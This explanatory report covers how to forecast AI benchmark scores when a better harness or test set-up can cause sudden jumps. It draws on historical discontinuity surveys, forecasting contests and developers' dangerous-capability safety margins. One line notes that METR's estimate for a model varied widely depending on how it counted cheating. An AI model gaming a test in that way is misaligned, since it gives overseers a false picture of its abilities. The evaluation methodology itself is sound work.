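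They found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead of its earlier rate. Ten were clear breaks worth more than a century of earlier progress, including the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The other 53 were smaller, or followed such irregular progress that the break was less certain.

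The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one had the range to do it in 1919. The record speed for carrying a military load across the Atlantic then moved 351 years ahead of its trend. A better harness can likewise make benchmark scores jump by revealing abilities that models had gained gradually.

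The size of a jump can depend heavily on the measure used. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives in energy released per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

Two of the 38 trends concern AI: chess ratings and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither contains a jump of ten years or more, but the image-recognition contest had only two years of results before 2012.

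### Why the survey gives no yearly odds for AI

Clear, century-sized jumps occurred at an average rate of one per trend every thousand years. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. But it studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps in them. For these reasons, the average does not imply a 0.1% chance that a given AI benchmark will jump next year.

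The rate also depends on how one counts the years. When AI Impacts pools the years from all the trends, the rate is only about 0.02% a year, because a few trends include thousands of years with poor data. If one counts new data points instead of years, an average of 1.4% were clear, century-sized jumps. Those jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

Trends in a single feature of a product, such as ship size or building height, jumped far more often than trends in how well a product does its main job. The first group averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend. The second averaged 0.3, though that figure comes from only two jumps in six trends. A benchmark score could belong to either group, since it is meant to measure general performance but often covers one narrow skill.

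### When does extra hardware cause a jump?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether more hardware could cause a sudden jump in AI progress. If adding computing power is an inexpensive way to get large gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reaches any given level. Hardware would then cause a jump only if using more of it suddenly became profitable, for instance because of a new algorithm. AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect this.

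OpenAI's o1 came close to being such a case, because its training suddenly gave developers a reason to spend more compute on each answer.

The argument also depends on people rarely leaving easy gains unused. Testers are more likely to do so, since they may keep the same computers for years, as the Swedish chess association did. The argument therefore applies better to what the best systems can do than to scores on a chart.

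AI Impacts made this argument before it had finished its survey, when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years and called the base rate "extremely low". The finished survey contains many more, although most are not clear breaks.

### What speedrunners' records suggest

Speedrunners try to finish a computer game as fast as possible, and their records form much longer series than AI benchmark scores do. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) covers 1,731 records in 25 categories. Each category has its own rules, so a change in what players are allowed to do does not appear as a jump in an existing series.

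They found that improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate, and they fitted a similar model to AI benchmarks:

ln(size of improvement in logits) = α + β ln(t) + ε

Here t is the number of records so far, α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is random error. Each benchmark has its own α, but these values are assumed to come from one shared distribution, so data from the other benchmarks can help estimate α for a benchmark with only three or four records.

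For AI benchmarks, the average α was −1.545 and the average β was −0.573. The typical first improvement is therefore e^(−1.545), or 0.21 logits, and the typical fifth is 0.085 logits. Starting from a score of 50%, these improvements would add about 5 and 2 percentage points.

Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model without the latest improvement in each of 254 benchmarks, then tested it on those improvements. The model's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because every one of those benchmarks had improved. They also could not tell from the data whether improvements shrink according to this formula or exponentially.

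The random error matters most for jumps. Its standard deviation is about 1 on the natural-log scale, so roughly one improvement in 50 should be at least 7.4 (e²) times the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla loosely describe this as a tenfold improvement once in 50. With a standard deviation of exactly 1, an improvement at least ten times the typical size would occur about once in 90.

These odds are per record, not per year, so large improvements should come sooner on a benchmark that attracts many attempts. No benchmark in the data had more than 14 records, so any statement about the fiftieth is an extrapolation. The model also leaves out lasting changes in the rate of progress. A few speedrunning series switched abruptly from slow to fast improvement, but such switches were too rare to model.

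### The forecasts for MATH

In August 2021 the best published score on MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems for school students, was 6.9%. The research group that created the benchmark started a forecasting contest with prize money on the platform Hypermind. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that participants predicted a score of 12.7% for 30 June 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. Google researchers announced a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, about three years earlier than participants had predicted.

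If the Google researchers had published one day later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, because the best earlier result they list was 6.9%.

Hypermind limited how widely participants could spread their predictions, which made some forecasts look more confident than they were. But this does not explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought 50.3% would very likely have been outside his 95% range even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid a separate forecasting group to predict the score in 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

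Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on maths web pages and scientific papers, set the new record. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested it with single answers and with majority voting. The table shows results for the largest models. Voting used 64 answers per problem on MATH and 40 on GSM8K, the easier set of school problems.

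| Model | MATH, one answer | MATH, voting | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8% | Not listed | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Minerva | 33.6% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

On MATH, the extra training added 25 points and voting then added 17. The split might differ if voting came first, but the MATH score for PaLM with voting alone is missing. All four scores are available for GSM8K, where voting added 18 to 20 points and training only 2 to 4, depending on the order. PaLM could already solve many GSM8K problems some of the time, so its sampled answers included correct ones that voting could select. On MATH, voting probably depended on the extra training.

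Voting made the forecast's miss larger, but the forecast would have been much too low even without it. Minerva scored 33.6% with a single answer per problem, and OpenAI's davinci-002, a general model that Lewkowycz and colleagues tested for comparison, scored 19.1%.

Erdil and Sevilla's model, fitted to results from before Minerva, also makes the jump look unlikely. The rise from 6.9% to 50.3% is 2.6 logits, about 12 times the typical first improvement. The model gives a first improvement of that size a 1% to 2% chance.

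Forecasts improved once people knew about the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the score for June 2023, and the result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his range (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). In a separate tournament, experienced general forecasters who had not allowed for Minerva put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, then raised their forecasts in a later round.

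The 69.6% also depended on which set-ups the question allowed. The same research had gained about 10 more points by replacing voting with a better way to choose answers, but that method used training data the rules did not permit. In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code, but this did not count either, because the rules banned calculators. Two forecasters with the same view of AI progress could have made forecasts 15 points apart if they read the rules differently.

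### Forecasting with weak and strong harnesses

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the set-up with two forecasts, made in early 2025 for three agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Cybench (hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). The low-elicitation forecast assumes a simple harness, and the high-elicitation forecast assumes the best published harnesses.

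Their method has two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The second step predicts the benchmark score from the rating:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The researchers fitted the straight line only to models that set a new high rating when they were released, because they wanted to predict the best available model. They fitted the S-shaped curve to all the models, assuming that rating and score are related in the same way for strong and weak ones. Using two steps helps because many more models have ratings than have agentic benchmark scores, so the forecast of general progress does not depend on only a few results.

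They chose this method after comparing six methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks. They fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones. Predicting a rating from the date, and then a score from the rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for predicting the score from the date alone. A method that replaced the rating with an index of several benchmarks had a slightly smaller error of 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

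The rating also predicts performance on agentic work only loosely. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical ratings, 1285 and 1284, but scored 20.6% and 33.1% on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness.

That harness gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in it on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and based the low forecast on those runs alone. For the high forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards, nearly all of which used different harnesses. The best public harness known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 29 points more than the simple one.

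| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Low forecast reaches 90% | High forecast reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the SWE-bench Verified forecasts as 55% and 85%. The better harnesses were equivalent to almost two years of progress on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench they were equivalent to six months, probably because few people had yet tried to improve harnesses for that benchmark.

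For RE-Bench, the researchers had METR's scores for eight models but none from strong harnesses, so they made only one forecast, a score of 0.73 in January 2026. They expected models to match human experts, a score of 1, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### What scores did the models reach?

SWE-bench Verified allows the clearest comparison. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best score from a major developer by January 2026 and about 6 points below the high forecast of 87%. The benchmark's public leaderboard listed the same model at 74.4% with the minimal mini-swe-agent harness, about 20 points above the low forecast of 54%.

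The second comparison is less exact, because mini-swe-agent has fewer tools than the forecasters' harness but allows longer runs. The 500 problems are the same, although developers have sometimes left some out, as OpenAI did with o3. Even if such differences moved the score by a few points, the low forecast would still have been far too low.

The forecasters had expected strong harnesses to score 33 points higher than a simple one in January 2026, but the actual gap was about 6.5 points. Newer models probably do more of the planning, testing and correcting that once required an elaborate harness, and many of them reason at length in any harness. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because their data came almost entirely from models that weren't trained to reason this way. Progress was faster than predicted with the simple harness, but not with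 the best ones. The forecast for the best harnesses may have been too high partly because its curve rises towards 100%, with no allowance for faulty tasks.

The Cybench forecasts are harder to judge. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench tasks it was given, which is above both forecasts for January 2026. But the model had ten attempts at each task, and the extra attempts alone could account for its 10-point lead over the high forecast. A fair check of the RE-Bench forecast would need METR's original tasks, time limits and scoring scale. That forecast's interval for reaching expert level is so wide that almost any result would fit.

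### How large were the errors, and in which direction?

The table puts the forecasts with clear outcomes on one scale, where a positive error means the forecast was too low. Besides MATH, the 2021 contest covered MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), a video-recognition test, and an image-recognition test with pictures altered to fool the model.

| Forecast | Predicted | Reached | Error in points | Error in logits |
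|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple harness, January 2026 | 54% | 74.4% | +20.4 | +0.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.4 |
| Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best harness, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 | −0.5 |

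Four of the six forecasts were too low, and, measured in logits, the largest underestimate was four times the largest overestimate. The forecasters also underestimated the two contest results that fell outside their 90% ranges, on MATH and MMLU.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews more recent predictions, which its author made in mid-January. By early March, the one for the 50% time horizon on software tasks also seemed clearly too low. Ge and colleagues' plain S-curve for the same measure failed within weeks as well.

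These cases are too few to show how large an error to expect. The six forecasts in the table come from only two exercises, and the four from 2021 come from the same contest, with largely the same participants. Forecasts that miss badly also attract more attention than those that turn out roughly right. On MATH, training contributed more than voting, and on SWE-bench Verified, the models improved faster than expected in a simple harness, so the test set-up was not the main cause of either of the two largest misses.

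## How should a forecast allow for jumps?

A forecaster can treat a change of test set-up as a separate event, with its own probability and effect on the score, and add it to the ordinary trend. This hardly moves the central forecast, but it can make a very high score many times more likely.

### A trend, some noise and a possible jump

All the numbers in this example are invented. The best score on a benchmark is 30%. In a fixed set-up it has been rising by 1 logit a year, and yearly results vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Each year there is also a 25% chance that someone finds a much better set-up, which would add 1.5 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The forecast for next year is

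score in logits = −0.85 + 1 + noise + jump

where −0.85 is 30% in logits, and the jump is zero unless someone finds the better set-up.

To pass 80%, the score has to exceed 1.39 logits. Without a jump, the expected score is 0.15 logits, or 54%. The target is 1.23 logits higher, about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chance of passing it is only 0.7%. With a jump, the expected score is 1.65 logits, or 84%. The noise and the uncertain size of the jump combine to give a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.90, and the chance of passing 80% is 62%. Weighting the two cases gives

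0.75 × 0.7% + 0.25 × 62% ≈ 16%

The median forecast rises only from 54% to 58%, because most years have no jump. Publishing only the median would hide nearly all of the effect.

| Yearly chance of a jump | Median score | Score with a 10% chance of being beaten | Chance of passing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 69% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 55% | 71% | 4% |
| 10% | 55% | 75% | 7% |
| 25% | 58% | 87% | 16% |
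| 50% | 67% | 92% | 31% |

Raising the chance of a jump by 10 percentage points raises the chance of passing 80% by about 6 points, so the forecast depends mostly on the chance of a jump, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. The size of the jump also matters. If the chance of a jump is 25%, the chance of passing 80% is 10% when jumps average 1 logit and 21% when they average 2.

In relative terms, the jump term matters most for distant targets. It raises the chance of passing a score of 60% by about half, from 31% to 46%, and the chance of passing 95% from practically zero to 2%.

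The historical record gives no yearly rate of jumps for AI benchmarks, so the 25% has to come from judgement about the particular benchmark. It helps to split that judgement in two. A forecaster might estimate a 50% chance that existing models have this much headroom and, if they do, a 50% chance each year that someone uses it. The chance of at least one jump in two years is then 38%, because a year without a jump is some evidence that the headroom doesn't exist. If each year instead brought an independent 25% chance, the two-year figure would be 44%.

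A jump of 1.5 logits is similar to Claude Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench when it was switched to the Claude Code harness. Switching between competent harnesses has usually added much less. If the current harness already does its basic jobs well, the forecast jump should be both less likely and smaller.

### Extrapolation, double counting and overlap

The first error is to mistake a one-time jump for a faster rate of progress. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 39% in a year, a gain of 2.5 logits, with 1 from better models and 1.5 from a new harness. If progress then returns to 1 logit a year, the score will be 64% the following year, but someone who extrapolates the whole gain will predict 89%.

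Running last year's best model in the new harness helps to distinguish the effect of the harness from faster progress in the models. If last year's model scores about 19%, it is 1 logit behind the new model, just as it was in the old harness, and there is no sign of faster progress.

A forecaster can also mistake a faster trend for a one-time gain. The first reasoning models raised scores and also made them improve faster, so a forecast that treated them as a one-time gain would have been too low. Until a second result arrives, a forecaster can put some weight on each possibility.

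One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) guards against the first error. It concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress, measured against the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly caused much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further, so one year of fast gains after a change of harness would not normally qualify.

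The second error is to count set-up gains twice. The example assumes that the trend of 1 logit a year comes from a fixed set-up, but most public records mix harnesses. Suppose the record rose by 4 logits in four years and 1.5 of them came from a single change of harness. Without that change, the trend is 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 logits a year. A 25% yearly chance of a 1.5-logit jump adds an average of 0.375 logits a year, which brings the total back to 1. A forecaster who adds that 0.375 to the full trend of 1 logit a year expects 1.375 logits a year, or 5.5 over four years instead of 4.

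In the example, correcting this mistake lowers the chance of passing 80% from 16% to 11% and the median from 58% to 49%. The noise estimate can cause a similar error, because a standard deviation estimated from a record with past jumps already includes some of their effect. The high forecast by Pimpale and colleagues mixes results from many harnesses, so adding a full jump term to it would count some gains twice. Their low forecast would not have this problem.

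The third error is to add up gains that overlap. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. A larger token budget lets it solve 20 more, and a harness with compaction lets it solve 25 more, but 15 tasks are in both groups. Together the changes raise the score to 70%. Adding the percentage-point gains gives 85%, and adding the gains in logits still gives 81%.

Changes can also reinforce each other. Without compaction, a model may fill its context long before it uses a large budget, so neither compaction nor a larger budget does much alone. Only testing the changes together can reliably measure their joint effect. If nobody has done that, the largest single gain is a safer starting point than the sum of the separate gains.

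### Signs of headroom

Five signs suggest that an existing model could score higher in a better set-up.

| Sign | How to check it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores still rise at the budget cap | Plot tasks solved against tokens used, and count the failed runs that stopped at the cap | Another limit may flatten the curve |
| The test switches off features that the product uses | Compare the test's settings with the product's, then turn the features on one at a time | The tasks may not need those features |
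| The developer's harness beats the public one | Run one model in both, on the same tasks and with the same budget | The developer may have tuned its harness to the benchmark |
| Runs become cheaper | Compare the cost of a full-length run with the tester's spending limit | Models may stop before they reach a higher cap |
| The maintainers plan a rule change | Read the change log and open proposals | The change may lower scores |

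A curve that levels off is weaker evidence than one that still rises. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, turn limits and poor handling of long conversations can all create a false plateau. A forecaster should therefore check why runs ended. If most failed runs hit a time limit, more tokens won't help until the tester extends that limit.

Missing features are often the easiest sign to spot, since developers usually document how their products work. ARC-AGI-3's official harness deleted private reasoning that ChatGPT and Codex kept. Developers can make similar omissions in their own tests. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its safety evaluations lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting and picking the best of several answers, but judged that it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

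The measured gap between scores on a public harness and an in-house harness gives the most direct estimate of headroom. For Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the gap was about 0.4 logits. It counts as headroom only in a forecast of public-harness scores, because the best published score already includes the gain from the in-house harness.

Falling prices matter when a test has a spending limit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold each year, but that estimate doesn't apply to the price of tokens from the newest model, so the forecaster needs the model's actual price and the tester's spending limit. If the price per token and the number of tokens per task both halve, the same money pays for four times as many attempts.

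A planned rule change is the only one of the five signs that may come with a date. If the change makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones, the forecaster should expect a new benchmark rather than a jump on the old one.

All five signs come from known jumps, which makes them look more reliable than they are, because people rarely write about benchmarks that showed the same signs but never jumped. It makes sense to raise the estimated chance of a jump when several signs appear together, but not to treat any of them as a prediction.

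### Wording a question that resolves cleanly

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one official harness and 99.9% in the other. A forecasting question about whether a model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3, with no harness specified, could reasonably have been resolved as either yes or no on the same day, depending on which score was used.

Here is a similarly vague question about another benchmark:

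> Will an AI system score 80% on Terminal-Bench by the end of 2027?

A clearer version might read:

> Will a publicly available model solve at least 80% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 31 December 2027, using the version of the PI harness current on 1 January 2027? The model may use only the tools in that harness, with no web search. Each attempt is limited to eight hours and 30 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning. The score is the average over five attempts at every task. Only the last submission counts, and it must pass every check. An attempt that uses leaked answers fails. The benchmark's maintainers must publish or confirm the result by 31 January 2028.

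The version number "4.0" fixes the tasks, tools, machine resources and scoring. The question still has to specify the harness, because Terminal-Bench allows several, and switching to the PI harness lowered Claude Opus 5's score but raised GPT-6 Astra's.

The budget needs a unit as well as a number. McFadyen and colleagues found published limits expressed in output tokens, turns and hours, and had to convert them before comparing tests. Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, a limit that includes input tokens can be reached far sooner than one that counts only output tokens.

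The phrase "every task" prevents a tester from dropping tasks that crash. The rule on leaked answers matters because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

A new model may be unable to connect to a frozen harness that has gone out of date. The question's rules can allow changes that only restore the connection and forbid any that add memory, tools or instructions. The rules should also cover what happens if the maintainers withdraw version 4.0. Voiding the question is simple, while a rerun on archived tasks would let the forecast still be scored, but someone would have to pay for it.

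Wording a forecast question clearly can prevent disputes and also change the right forecast. In the invented example, if the question requires the set-up to stay the same, the jump term disappears and the chance of passing 80% falls from 16% to 0.7%.

### When to forecast the best score under any set-up

The right set-up for a forecast, as for a benchmark, depends on its purpose. Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a system's maximum ability by taking its best score from several harnesses. An attacker can choose any harness, so forecasts of dangerous abilities should usually predict the best score under any set-up.

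Cost still matters because, as McFadyen and colleagues note, high-budget results show what well-funded groups could achieve, while low-budget results show what everyone else could easily achieve. A forecast about misuse by individuals could allow any harness but cap the cost at, say, $100 per task. A forecast about governments could set no cap.

Even an open question should exclude human help during the run, copied answers and any program written for particular test tasks. It should also require someone to repeat the winning run, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. A jump is more likely when more people try for one, so forecasters should give a popular benchmark a higher chance of a jump than an obscure one with the same headroom.

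Publishing both forecasts is often best. The difference between them is a forecast of the headroom, which people can check separately, as they can with the two forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues.

### How developers allow for better elicitation

Developers test models for dangerous abilities and strengthen their safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. A model that tests below the threshold may later cross it with a new harness, so developers need a safety margin, a plan to test again, or both.

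OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use, because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI adds safety margins, though the passage gives no number for them, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. The company published the document in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, but its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety policy. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes the same lower-bound principle in the older framework, along with a plan to combine scalable tests that need few resources with less frequent but more rigorous ones.

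The highest tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the critical level, describes what a model can do with tools, so new tools alone could move a model into it. OpenAI first thought that GPT-6 Astra might reach this level. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company concluded from further evidence that the model did, given "the right tools and access". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the details may change.

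The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models it tested and the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gains suggest that a single strong technique could have used up the whole buffer.

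The jump model can be used to estimate a numerical margin. Suppose an AI model is dangerous if it can score 80% on some test, and jumps have the same invented yearly chance and size as before. The AI model itself does not change, so there is no trend to add. If it scores 30% today, there is about a 4% chance that a better set-up will take it past 80% within a year. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to apply the stronger safeguards to any model that scored above 19%. If the yearly chance of a jump were 10% instead of 25%, this cut-off would rise to a score of 25%. The inputs are too uncertain to give a precise margin, but a developer can publish its assumptions so that others can challenge them.

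Retesting shortens the time a jump can go unnoticed. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It publishes an analysis sooner when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These triggers mainly concern new or internal models, so the effect of a better harness for a model already on sale might not be assessed until the next regular report. Scores can jump before then, as when Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench more than doubled in two weeks.

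Testing more often can leave too little time to do each test well. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval between evaluations from three months to six because rushed elicitation produced worse tests. A quick automated test every month, with a thorough one whenever the score rises sharply, would partly avoid this problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that governments use monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, and that concrete events trigger a reassessment. A gain of 1 logit by an existing model in a new harness could be one such event.

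Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google's framework now has tracked tiers below the critical ones, which give an earlier warning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation and assesses the model against both kinds of tier. A lower tier can serve as a margin if the gap between the tiers is larger than a plausible jump.

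A proposal from OpenAI's leaders shows how hard it is to find a suitable measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity doesn't depend on an agent's harness, so it won't jump when the harness changes, but it also won't show whether the change has made the model more dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

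### Will set-up gains fade?

One objection to the jump term is that future models may not need elaborate harnesses. A strong model could write whatever tools it needs during the task. Developers can also train a model with a few general tools, such as a command line, until it plans and checks its work without instructions from a harness.

The shrinking gap between scores with simple and strong harnesses on SWE-bench Verified provides some support. On a rough comparison, the gap fell from 1.2 logits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025 to 0.4 for Opus 4.5 at the end of the year. The 100% ceiling on scores can't explain this fall, because the gap is measured in logits rather than percentage points.

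Other results suggest the opposite. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet at maximum effort it gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize changed the harness. Newer models also tended to gain more from larger token budgets on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but his experiment did not support this.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all set-up gains alike. A capable model can plan, retry a failed command and check its answer without instructions from a harness. But it can't run a search program without a way to execute code, recover reasoning that the harness has deleted, or raise its own token budget or memory limit. Gains from instructions should therefore shrink as models improve, while gains from permissions and resources may last or grow, because a stronger model can do more with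 them.

Gundlach and colleagues consider the objection but think harnesses are more likely to remain important or become more important. They expect systems to combine several models, and developers to design each model and its harness together. They also allow that developers may soon find the best designs, after which harnesses would stop improving. Their data cover too short a period to test any of these predictions.

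AI systems may also speed up work on harnesses. If automatic improvements like the one that helped GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2 arrived every few weeks, scores would follow a steeper trend instead of jumping occasionally. A forecaster should then move those gains from the jump term into the trend.

Even if the objection is right, forecasting may not get easier. If a new model has learned to do what the harness once did, the gain appears in the simple set-up when that model comes out. That may be partly why the forecast for a simple harness on SWE-bench Verified was far too low.

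For now, forecasters can reasonably use a smaller jump term for coding benchmarks that already give models a command line and a generous budget, and keep a larger one for benchmarks that restrict memory, tools or time. In the invented example, halving the yearly chance of a jump from 25% to 12.5% would lower the chance of passing a score of 80% to about 8%, which is still more than ten times the chance without a jump.
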